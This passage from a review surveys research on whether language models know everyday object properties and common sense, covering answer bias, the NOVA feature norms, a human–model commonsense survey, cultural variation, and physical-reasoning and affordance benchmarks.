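| 87% | 3% | 7% | 33% |
| 75% | 1% | 10% | 11% |

NOVA's share of false entries could be anywhere in this range, or outside it. The bottom row is more likely if GPT-4o was strict about calling features true, and the top row is closer if it accepted nearly all of them. Readers can't calculate the share because Suresh and colleagues report neither the two rates behind their final d′ nor how many of the 6,122 unanimous pairs were true.

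People judged a random sample of 10,545 pairs, so NOVA should have accepted about 900 of them. Counting how often people rejected those 900 would give an error rate for the whole table without any new data.

### The similarity test

The researchers also tested whether NOVA predicts which objects people find similar. They looked for triplets of objects on which NOVA and the table of listed features disagreed. For example, an accordion is closer to a flute than to a geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the listed features. Thirty-one students judged 1,424 such triplets, choosing which of two objects was more similar to the third. The majority choice matched NOVA on 86.2% of the triplets.

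The researchers included only triplets on which the two tables gave opposite answers, choosing concepts where the tables differed most. They left out the many easy triplets that both tables would get right, so the result doesn't measure general accuracy. Any choice that went against NOVA counted for the table of listed features, which NOVA beat by 86 to 14.

The other table was not a strong baseline. It used few lists per concept and randomly left out more than half of the merged features, so an accordion and a flute could easily end up with little in common. The McRae or Leuven norms would have been a harder test. fastText, a simpler word-based system, agreed with the students on 60.4% of the same triplets. This comparison is more informative because it shows that NOVA contains information beyond simple counts of which words appear together.

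As with GPT-3's lists, a good similarity score doesn't show that individual features are correct. Some errors could even raise NOVA's score. If the models wrongly gave the same property to every musical instrument, the accordion would move closer to the flute, and the score would improve.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Flan-T5's tendency to answer "true" is an example of answer bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. Survey researchers have long known that people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, by an estimated 10% or so.

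People tend to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, but in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English. Braun tested GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral Small and Gemma 2 on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question was worded in several ways, including a neutral version that offered two labels for a passage and a yes/no version that asked whether the first label was correct. In English, GPT-4o chose the first label 63% of the time in the neutral version but answered "yes" only 37% of the time in the yes/no version. The other four models also shifted towards "no". German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

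The models' answers in English seem to reflect a tendency to reject whatever label the question proposes, more than a bias towards the word "no". Braun concludes that the bias is towards the word itself, regardless of what it means, based on a version that asked whether the model disagreed with the first label, so that "no" meant accepting it. Four of the five models answered "no" more often than Braun's baseline, which was how often each had chosen the second label. But "no" to this question corresponds to the first label, so a consistent model would have answered "no" as often as it had chosen the first label. GPT-4o had chosen the first label 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also gave fewer "no" answers than consistency required.

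On either reading, the same tendency would lead GPT-4o to reject true properties when it checks features. Yet in NOVA it seems to have accepted nearly everything that Flan-T5 passed on to it. A tendency seen in questions about legal clauses may not carry over to questions about objects such as cellos.

Newer models lean too, and in different directions. In July 2026, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, reported on 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The questions were small exercises in logic. If someone is probably going to be at the party, is it true that they might be there? The researchers measured the lean by subtraction:

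bias = accuracy when the right answer is "yes" − accuracy when the right answer is "no"

A model that always answers "yes" scores 1, one that always answers "no" scores −1, and one with no preference scores 0. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 0.84 and a small Gemma 4 model −0.66. The larger commercial models had weaker preferences. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward "yes" (0.10), while Opus 4.7 (−0.25) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.34) leaned toward "no". Only 9 of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds of question.

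In three of the four model families that came in several sizes, the lean tended to shrink as models got larger, though never smoothly. In the fourth, it grew. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so their results may not hold for models that reason before answering. The feature checks with Flan-T5 and GPT-4o also asked for immediate one-word answers, so comparing them with these results is fair in that respect.

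The same subtraction gives Flan-T5 a bias of −0.14 in the 2023 study, a slight lean towards "false", since it was right on 76% of true pairs and 90% of false ones. In the NOVA study it leaned towards "true" instead. The model was the same and the prompts were similar, but the answer keys differed. The Leuven key listed some obscure local facts as true, while the NOVA key came from people who accepted anything that is sometimes true, and it included only pairs on which they all agreed. A model's lean therefore depends partly on the questions and on who decides the correct answers, so a researcher can't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere.

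Negative wording can also cause errors. Hasan and colleagues asked some questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and others with "not correct" or "not valid", which should make no difference to the answer. Sonnet 4.6 got 79% right with the first wording and 17% with the second. The word "not" can make a question seem to invite agreement ("Is it not correct that...?"), which may explain much of the gap. But feature norms also contain many negatives. The animal features that Flan-T5 most often rejected when the Leuven raters accepted them include "can't fly", "is not a pet", "is not poisonous" and "doesn't make a sound". Answering "false" to one of these might reflect a lack of knowledge about the animal, or only confusion over what "false" means when the property is already negative.

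A d′ score doesn't measure answer bias, so a model biased towards "yes" can have the same d′ as one biased towards "no". In NOVA, the second model can remove features that the first, Flan-T5, accepted too easily. But if the first model were biased towards "no", the second couldn't restore the features it wrongly rejected.

### Comparing probabilities instead

A researcher can avoid "yes" and "no" answers by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, did this with pairs such as "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold". They were studying social stereotypes, but used associations from the McRae norms, where the answer is known, to check that their method worked.

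They found 12 pairs of opposite features in the norms, such as hot and cold or hard and soft, and collected the concepts that went with either one. The median pair had 17 concepts. For each concept they calculated a score:

score for "hot" = p(is hot) / (p(is hot) + p(is cold))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a phrase such as "is hot" after "The oven", averaged over the tokens so that longer phrases aren't penalized. If p were 0.06 for "is hot" and 0.03 for "is cold", the score would be 0.67. A general tendency to say "yes" can't affect the score, because the model never answers a question.

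Stepanova and colleagues then checked whether concepts that people call hot scored higher than those that people call cold. All nine versions of open models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, separated the opposites well. The results were weaker for warm and cool. Nearly everything on that list keeps people warm, such as a coat, a bed and earmuffs, and the clear exception is the cucumber, so the result may depend on one or two items.

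The models' scores were spread across the whole range, while the human scores clustered near 0 and 1. Stepanova and colleagues explain that people universally associate ovens with heat, whereas a model also gives some probability to a cold oven. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people have firmer views about ovens than models do.

The human scores don't support that, because they came from feature lists and the calculation counts only the volunteers who mentioned one of the two opposites. If eight of the 30 people wrote "hot" for an oven and nobody wrote "cold", the human score would be almost 1, although 22 people had mentioned neither. People know that an oven is cold when it is off, but they leave it out of a list because it isn't worth mentioning. Under NOVA's rule that "sometimes true" counts as true, they would presumably accept both "hot" and "cold". A model that gives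 "The oven is cold" a fair probability may be closer to what people know than the lists are, or it may only reflect how often people write about cold ovens.

This check also can't cover latent properties, because its features all come from what volunteers wrote down. To test latent properties, researchers would need to compare sentence probabilities with people's yes/no answers about features that hardly anyone lists, such as a beer bottle's neck.

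## Comparing models with the spread of human opinion

Anyone who scores a model against human consensus has to decide what to do when people disagree. Suresh and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of pairs on which people disagreed when they tested models for NOVA, so their test couldn't show whether the models were unsure about the same pairs.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, kept people's disagreements in the data. They gave 35 models a survey that about 2,000 people had already taken, and scored models and people by the same rules. They treated each model first as one more person taking the survey, then as a substitute for a whole population. (They published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, with the same main figures.) Most of the survey's statements aren't about the properties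 of objects, but the study gives separate scores for those about the physical world.

### One survey for people and models

The human answers come from an earlier study by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts. In September 2022, 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, nearly all in the United States, rated statements from a pool of 4,407. About 29% of the pool came from two databases built for AI research, with entries such as "A ball is round." The rest were aphorisms from books, claims from the news and political campaign emails, and sentences by online volunteers, such as "5 is a lot bigger than 1." Each person rated 50 statements, and each statement received about 23 ratings.

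People and models answered two questions about a statement: whether they agreed with it, and whether most other people would. The consensus score is the share of statements on which a respondent's own view matches that of the human majority. The awareness score is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority's view. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two by taking their geometric mean, which they call commonsensicality:

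commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Suppose a model answers a survey of ten statements. It gives the majority answer on eight and correctly predicts the majority answer on nine, so its consensus is 80% and its awareness is 90%. Its commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 85%. The geometric mean penalizes imbalance, so a model with scores of 100% and 50% would get 71%, although the ordinary average is 75%.

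The consensus and awareness scores can differ because a respondent may hold a minority view and know it. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score. Models usually didn't make this distinction. About 90% of the time, they gave the same answer when asked whether they agreed and whether most people would, so the second question added little. Most of the exceptions were aphorisms, though 15 of the 35 models also gave two different answers about whether a bag carried out of a fast-food shop will be full of food.

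That example also shows a weakness of the scores, which give a statement with a narrow majority as much weight as one that everybody accepts. If two of the 12 people who agreed about showing up had disagreed instead, the majority would have gone the other way. The scores still treat one answer to each statement as correct, even though people's votes decide which one.

### How the models scored

Mixtral-8x22B, an open model that the French company Mistral released in April 2024, scored the highest of the 35 models, at 82.3%. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with each participant on the 50 statements that the participant had rated, and it did better than 64.5% of the participants. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median participant's 79.4%.

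A model can score above the median without being more like a person. A model that always chose the majority's answer would score 100%, but hardly anyone answers that way. Comparisons with individuals are also noisy because each person judged only 50 statements. Chance alone can easily move a person's score by five or six points, so a model with a small but real advantage over the typical participant will still score below many of them.

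Larger models tended to do better. Across 23 models from six families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score 8.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). The trend was clearest for Flan-T5, whose scores rose from 34% for the smallest version to 80% for the largest. It was absent in Llama 2, where the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 75%, 47% and 64%.

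Newer and more popular models had no clear advantage. GPT-5 scored 75.7%, below the 80.4% of Flan-T5 XXL, which Google had released almost three years earlier. Scores correlated only weakly with how often users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, preferred a model's replies (the correlation was 0.22, which could be due to chance). The results are a poor guide to the models in use in December 2026, because GPT-5, from August 2025, was the only model in the study released after June 2024, and the researchers told it to leave out any reasoning.

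One objection is that people had an advantage, because each participant's own vote helped decide the majority. In response, Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the scores with each model's vote added to the human votes. The scores rose by one or two points and the ranking hardly changed. Only one more model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, would pass the original human median with its new score, so this advantage explains little of the result.

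### Physical facts, opinions and aphorisms

The earlier survey also asked people to label each statement as physical or social, fact or opinion, and literal or figurative. Nguyen and colleagues used these labels to score the models on each type separately. The types in this table overlap.

| | All statements | Physical world | Facts | Opinions | Figures of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B (April 2024) | 82.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 80.2% | 78.5% |
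| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 80.6% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| Flan-T5 XXL (October 2022) | 80.4% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 79.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 75.7% | 79.4% | 77.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 75.4% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 73.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75.2% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.6% |

All six models scored higher on statements about the physical world than on the survey as a whole, and lower on opinions, so opinions account for part of their low scores. Figures of speech lowered the scores of four models, but not those of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Even on physical statements, GPT-5 scored only 79%. Flan-T5 XXL scored higher, although it had earlier answered that horses do not have eyes.

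GPT-5 is surely at least as good as Flan-T5 at answering factual questions about the physical world. Even GPT-4o, which has the lowest score in the table, got 97% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of simple scientific facts, such as what a magnet attracts. People get about 92%.

A likelier explanation is that newer models read general statements more strictly than people do. Nguyen and colleagues collected GPT-4o's explanations for some of its answers, including those to "People open a window when they feel hot." GPT-4o sometimes agreed with this statement and sometimes disagreed, but either way it explained that many people open a window and others turn on a fan or the air conditioning. The answers differed in whether they treated a common habit with exceptions as enough to make the statement true. A model's explanation may not reveal what produced its answer, and these are only a few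 examples. Still, the same ambiguity arises when a researcher asks whether a property such as "is brown" is true of a dog.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. To test whether models were giving their own view or trying to please the user, Nguyen and colleagues told three models that they were independent participants in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2%, well below the human median, to 81.3%, above it. GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.5 points, while GPT-3.5 fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models were probably giving their own view all along. Even if so, one paragraph of instructions changed GPT-4o's score by almost as much as the gap between GPT-5 and Mixtral-8x22B, so the finding that small open models rival the leading commercial ones may not hold with a different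 prompt.

The study offers only indirect evidence about knowledge of objects. Its 1,468 physical statements range from where to find a shirt to facts about biology, and Nguyen and colleagues don't separately score the ones about properties, such as the roundness of balls. They also don't give a usable human score for the physical statements. The "human median" row in their appendix gives 70.1% for the whole survey, which matches the median score of the statements rather than the participants' median of 79.4%. Most models scored below the median participant on the whole survey, but they may not have done so on the physical statements.

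### Treating one model as a crowd

The second half of the study compares the spread of people's answers with the spread of models' answers. Nguyen and colleagues treated the probability a model gives to "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, so if GPT-3.5 gives "yes" a probability of 95%, 95 of 100 respondents agree. Where a company withheld the probabilities, the researchers asked the model the same question 23 to 50 times and counted the answers.

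They then scored each statement instead of each respondent. A statement's consensus score is 0 if the population splits evenly and 1 if it is unanimous:

statement consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

A statement's awareness score is the share of the population that correctly predicts the majority view, and its combined score is again the geometric mean of consensus and awareness. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 thought most others would, which gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a combined score of 0.83. In GPT-3.5's imaginary population, 95% agreed but only 40% thought most others would, which gives a consensus of 0.90, an awareness of 0.40 and a combined score of 0.60.

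If a model captured human disagreement well, its statement scores would rise and fall with people's. The scores of the best three models, Falcon-180B, Flan-T5 XXL and Mixtral-8x7B, correlated with people's at 0.41 to 0.43. When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants into two random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60.

The gap between the models and the human limit is larger than it appears from these numbers. Each half of the participants supplied only 11 or 12 ratings per statement, but the researchers compared the models with the average of about 23 ratings, which is less noisy. The usual correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the full human scores. A model that matched the underlying human scores perfectly would therefore correlate with the measured scores at about 0.87, the square root of 0.75, and the best models reached about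 half that.

Some newer models did worse than older ones. GPT-3.5 scored 0.33 but GPT-4o only 0.13, because models like GPT-4o put nearly all their probability on one answer, even for questions that divide people. Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is instruction tuning and training on which answers people prefer, since both reward settling on a single reply.

A low correlation doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks information about what people disagree on. The probability of "yes" may only reflect the model's confidence in its own answer, and a person can be completely sure of something that half the population denies. The researchers accept that no theory requires a model's confidence to match the share of people who agree, but they point out that other studies have used this assumption to approximate public opinion with some success. Asking GPT-4o directly what percentage of people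 would agree might give a better estimate, but they didn't try this.

### Separating judgments from habits

A model can also differ from people because it favors one answer regardless of the statement. The smallest Flan-T5 scored 34% in the survey, while random guessing would score about 50%. A tendency to answer "no" would explain this, since people would accept most of the statements, but the commonsensicality score can't separate that tendency from real disagreement.

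Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to separate the two using word ratings. They had ten open models, including versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. One scale asked how strongly people experience a thing through touch, another how masculine or feminine a word seems. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which produced about 75 million ratings in all. A statistical model then divided each rating into parts:

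rating = overall average + effect of the word + bias of the model + the model's own judgment of the word + noise

Suppose the average rating for touch is 2 across all words and models, and "velvet" averages 4, so the effect of the word is +2. If one model rates everything half a point higher than the others, its bias is +0.5, and we would expect it to give velvet 4.5. If it averages 3.5 over its five attempts, the difference of −1 is due to how that model judges velvet in particular, and the variation among the five attempts is noise.

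On average, judgments shared by all the models made up 32.1% of the variation in the ratings, and each model's own judgments made up 16.9%. Bias and noise accounted for the remaining half. On the five sensory scales, the models' own judgments averaged 14.3% of the variation and were lowest for taste (9.7%). Their share was highest for gender associations (34%). These judgments were also consistent across scales. A model's departures from the others on 13 scales predicted its departures on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as another model's departures did.

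The figure of 16.9% probably also includes some rating habits. Kriegmair and Wulff define bias only as a tendency to rate everything higher or everything lower. Some models may instead avoid the middle of the scale, giving 5 where others give 4 and 0 where others give 1. If the two shifts cancel out, the model shows no overall bias, and the calculation treats its habit as judgments about particular words.

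Correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the model. Kriegmair and Wulff didn't run the same breakdown on individual people's ratings, so we can't tell whether models differ from one another more than people do. But if models have stable judgments of their own, asking one model the same question many times won't produce a varied population. Several models together might do better. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues found that the best single model explained about 17% of the variation in people's statement scores, while all 35 combined explained 36%.

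### Whose everyday knowledge

The majority opinion in the Nguyen study comes from English speakers on an American website, who were 44 years old on average and about 80% white. More than a fifth of the statements came from news stories and campaign emails, and for these the politics of the sample help decide which answer counts as common sense. Even within this group, people shared fewer beliefs than one might expect. *Commonsensicality*, the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the earlier survey, reports that most groups with a common set of beliefs include few people or share few beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method works for any population, and that a model's score would need to be recalculated for each one.

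Nationality may have little effect on how people judge the basic properties of objects. In an earlier comparison, Belgian feature tables and American similarity judgments gave almost the same picture of how reptiles and tools relate. Nationality matters more for how people use things and what they associate with them.

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five people from each of five regions of India about everyday customs. It recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of the five people agreed on it. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of those (39%). The rule for matching answers was strict. People in the North, West and Centre named silk as the auspicious fabric for celebrations, while people in the South named silk and cotton, and this counted as a disagreement. Other differences were clearer,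 such as the game people associated with the harvest festival, which was bull-taming in the South and kite flying in the Centre.

The researchers then put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the question named a region, only 13% to 21% of a model's answers were fully correct. Most of the others were partly right but left out a detail or added something the regional answer didn't contain, and 11% to 18% were wrong. In a second test, the questions named no region, and the models chose among answers from different regions. They picked answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than an even-handed choice would have produced. The size of this preference is uncertain because there were only five people per region and 79 questions in the second test, but it suggests that the models' answers about ordinary Indian life fit some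 Indians better than others.

Differences between languages are easy to confuse with differences between cultures. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote and translated questions about everyday life. One part has 103 questions, on topics such as the properties and uses of objects, that were written to avoid local customs and translated from English into 131 language varieties. The best commercial model still scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. The best open model scored on average more than 25 points lower in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than in those of Europe or East Asia. Because the questions were the same in every language, these gaps more likely reflect poor command of the language than a different view of the objects. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) also found large differences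 when five families of models wrote everyday sentences in English, Dutch, Spanish and Valencian.

Translated questions also leave out objects that English speakers don't use. *Ko-PIQA* (2025) notes that traditional tools and everyday objects in Korea differ from Western ones, and *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) takes its questions from Korean daily life for a similar reason. In the other part of *Global PIQA*, researchers wrote most of the questions directly in their own languages. About 60% of those chosen for the test involve local foods, customs or other cultural knowledge, so a model could know every property in the McRae norms and still get many of these questions wrong.

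## Question sets with fixed answers on colour, size, weight, parts and uses

Researchers have written thousands of questions about properties of objects that hardly anyone disputes, such as that lemons are yellow, bricks weigh more than leaves, and a tree's roots are below its trunk. These questions have fixed answers that don't depend on a majority opinion, as they would in a survey, so it is easy to compare models. They also test a good deal of knowledge that people seldom write down.

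### Colour and reporting bias

Bananas are the usual example of reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of phrases from books. Writers mention green because it means the banana is unripe, and leave out yellow because readers already assume it. A model that learned colours by counting such phrases would give green as the usual colour of bananas.

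Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, a few, or almost any colour. Then they compared the workers' answers with phrase counts from books and with the colours models predicted when completing sentences such as "Most bananas are".

| | One typical colour (carrot) | A few colours (apple) | Any colour (shirt) |
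|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in books that include a colour | 5.6% | 9.7% | 20.3% |
| Commonest colour in books matches people's | 44% | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-2's top colour matches people's | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| RoBERTa's top colour matches people's | 43% | 33% | 37% |

Writers named a colour for objects with one typical colour, like carrots, about a quarter as often as for objects that come in many, like shirts, as reporting bias would predict. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both from 2019, picked the right colour for about four in ten of the objects with one typical colour. That is far better than guessing (9%), but no better than counting phrases in books. This estimate is generous, because the researchers used whichever of several wordings worked best for each object.

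The models' predictions across all 11 colours matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias limits what a model can learn from text alone, which is reasonable for models of that size. They also expected the bias to harm predictions most for objects with one typical colour, and the models did rank the colours less accurately for those objects. This is weaker evidence, because the ranking for a lemon depends mostly on the order of the other ten colours, which lemons rarely have.

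Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and their captions, and found that it captured typical colours better than the text-only models did, though still imperfectly.

### What captions leave out

People who write captions leave things out too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked at where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after the picture. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, describe a spatial relation that the picture shows. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

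Kamath and colleagues didn't test colour because they concluded from Paik's results that models trained on pictures handle it well. They attribute this to colours looking much the same on different objects, such as black on shoes and on a horse. A model that has seen many yellow things can therefore recognise a yellow banana even if no caption mentions one. The same isn't true of "before", since the time before a football match looks nothing like the time before an exam.

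The models tested in all four areas date from 2024 or earlier. The older models, including 32 versions of CLIP, did badly. Training them on more data made no difference to their results on spatial relations or on "before" and "after". The best commercial models did much better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 98.5% of the time about whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another. OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on "before" and "after", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on counting.

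Only negation remained a serious problem for the best models. In this test, a model was shown an object and chose among four captions of the form "a photo of an object that is not" followed by an attribute. Three of the four attributes described the object, so a model that ignored the word "not" would nearly always be wrong. GPT-4o scored 22%, below the 25% expected by chance, and o1 did best with 65%.

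The title's claim that scale can't overcome the problem therefore fits the CLIP models better than the commercial ones. Companies don't disclose their training data, so they may have fixed the other three weaknesses by adding suitable examples, making the models larger, or both.

Kamath and colleagues also showed that people leave these things out by choice. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent, compared with 52% when people were asked to include this.

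### Weight, size and what breaks when dropped

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) contains 18,736 questions about physical properties, made by filling 14 templates with common objects. In one question, a pen, a coin, a pillow and a glass fall from a balcony, and the model chooses the one most likely to break. In another, four objects hit hockey pucks at the same speed, and the model chooses the puck that slides furthest, which requires knowing that a microwave is heavier than an egg. Twelve of the templates also have a reversed form, such as "least likely to break".

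Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested models including GPT-2, BERT and T5, most of them with under a billion parameters. The models did poorly when "most" was changed to "least", and their answers depended on the order of the options. Larger models were only slightly better. The researchers attribute these failures to a lack of experience of the physical world. But a model that answers "glass" to both the "most" and the "least" question may encode the fact that glasses break and fail only to register the change of wording. A wrong answer about the pucks is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a mistake about weight or about collisions.

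The test is also narrower than it looks from the number of questions. About 14,400 of the questions come from six lists of ten objects, so they test only 60 facts, such as whether bottles roll or soap is slippery. A model that is wrong about whether soap is slippery will get hundreds of questions wrong.

NEWTON, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, covers similar properties, including weight, fragility and sharpness. One of its questions, as later adapted, is whether someone packing a backpack should put a clothes hamper or ice cream at the top. The answer is the ice cream, but the scenario is unrealistic because few backpacks would hold a clothes hamper.

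Newer models do well on adapted versions of both tests. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It reduced each PROST question to a choice between two objects, such as whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack. It also added seven tasks, such as predicting whether a rubber duck floats or whether toffee dissolves in boiling water.

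Every question had a counterpart with the opposite answer ("harder to stack"), and a model got credit only if it answered both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The six models averaged 81% over the nine physical tasks, and at least three scored above 60% on each task. A model that answered 90% of individual questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would score 81%, so the models did better on individual questions than their average suggests.

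The result isn't directly comparable with the 2021 scores, since questions with two options are easier than questions with four. Han and colleagues also put two solved examples in the prompts for their own seven tasks, because the models did too poorly without them. Still, a model that ignored the difference between "easier" and "harder" would have scored zero on the stacking questions, so the newer models have largely overcome one of the main weaknesses that PROST revealed.

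Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know which parts of a model it uses to answer physical questions. They found the internal units that mattered most for one physical task and set those units to the values they would have had for the twin question. Accuracy on the other physical tasks fell by 16 percentage points on average, but accuracy on language, logic and social tasks fell by only 4. This suggests that models use partly the same mechanisms to answer different physical questions, and don't just look up separate memorised facts. Some of this overlap may come from the format, since seven of the nine tasks used the same kind of prompt.

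### How the parts of a thing fit together

Knowing an object also means knowing how its parts are arranged. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) chose 100 familiar things, such as eggs, trees and flashlights, and had three online workers sketch each one as a graph, with circles for the parts and labelled arrows for the relations between them. For example, an arrow marked "above" runs from a tree's trunk to its roots, and one marked "requires" runs from a flashlight's bulb to its batteries.

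The workers drew 2,752 relations, and a program worked out what followed from them. For example, if the trunk is above the roots, then the roots are below the trunk, and it is false that the roots are above the trunk. If the leaves are also above the trunk, they must be above the roots. This produced 11,720 statements, of which 59% were true.

The researchers asked two models then available to judge whether each statement was true. GPT-3 was right on 54% of the statements. Macaw, a question-answering system with 11 billion parameters, was right on 59%, the same score it would have got by always answering "true".

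Gu and colleagues also checked the models' answers against each other, using four rules:

- If A is next to B, then B is next to A.
- If A is above B, then B is not above A.
- If A is above B, then B is below A.
- If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

When some of a model's answers made a rule apply, its other answers broke that rule 43% of the time for GPT-3 and 19% for Macaw. One model accepted both that an egg's yolk surrounds the shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk. The sketches people drew contradicted one another on fewer than 1% of the statements.

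The two models contradicted themselves in different ways, partly because GPT-3 answered "true" to only 13% of all the possible statements about parts, while Macaw did so to 58%. GPT-3 often accepted that one part was above another but denied that the second was below the first, and it made this kind of error 71% of the time. Macaw accepted both a statement and its reverse, as with the yolk and the shell, 65% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-3.

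A bias toward one answer doesn't explain everything, though. Random guessing with "true" as frequent as in Macaw's answers would have accepted the reversed statement about 58% of the time, and guessing at GPT-3's rate would have accepted it about 13% of the time. Both models did somewhat worse than that. They may have had trouble telling the two statements apart because both contain the same words.

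The models seem to have held more correct information than their answers showed. Gu and colleagues took each model's confidence in every statement and used a program to find the set of answers that broke no rules and stayed as close as possible to those confidences. Accuracy rose to 70% for GPT-3 and 79% for Macaw. The test favoured this method somewhat, because the researchers had used the same rules to build the answer key. But a program can't work out from the rules alone whether the yolk or the shell is on the outside, so that information must have come from the models.

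### Typical uses and new ones

Most people can recall that knives are for cutting. They can also look at an unfamiliar object with a hard, sharp edge and infer that it would cut. A model that has read about knives can recall their use without being able to make that kind of inference, so a question about the normal use of a named object doesn't distinguish recall from inference.

*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) made recall less useful by setting 20 tasks in which the normal tool was missing. (An affordance is an action that an object makes possible.) In each task, the person or model had to choose a substitute from four objects. Two were associated with the missing tool but wouldn't work, one was irrelevant, and one would work but wasn't associated with the task. For hammering in a nail, the right choice was a saucepan, not a screwdriver or a saw. In other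 tasks, a wig replaced a broom, and a swimming cap replaced a glass for carrying water.

In a second experiment, the researchers also tried a version with nine options and one that showed the four objects as pictures. They tested 296 people in Britain and four models, which gave these scores when they had no special instructions to reason:

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
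| People | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 65% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 32% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 35% | not tested |

When GPT-4o was told to evaluate each object before choosing, its score with four options rose to 86%, which is not reliably different from people's. Among the older models, GPT-3.5 rejected the swimming cap because it is "designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". It identified the cap as waterproof but failed to apply that property to a new use. GPT-4o pointed out that the cap would hold water if turned upside down.

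Both GPT models did very badly on one question that 80% of people got right, which asked what to use to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The expected answer was a ruler, but the models usually chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing a ruler can cut a cucumber takes experience of handling objects. That may be so, but a peeler at least has a blade, and a single question is weak evidence.

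Models may also get some answers right by recall. Many people have used a towel to take a hot dish out of an oven, and many have written about it, so a model could know about that substitute without inferring anything. Fewer people have swept a floor with a wig, so a model is less likely to have read about that one.

*AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides the object's name from the model. The model gets eight possible descriptions, such as "conducts heat" or "sinks in water", and must work out which one fits the object. It can ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, surface and size, and a second model answers them. Five people also played a subset of the 1,009 games.

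People won 64% of their games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, won 46%, while GPT-5 won 36% and GPT-5 mini 23%. A player who guessed immediately would win one game in eight on average. Models scored between 55% and 76% when they were given the object's name and asked only for the right description. Jiang and colleagues take the gap between these scores and the game results as evidence that models rely on recall when they know the name.

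The difference probably has several causes. A player who doesn't know the object must both think of useful questions and draw conclusions from the answers, and the models learned very little from their questions after about the fifth. The researchers didn't test people who had been told the object's name, so we can't tell whether people would gain as much from knowing it.

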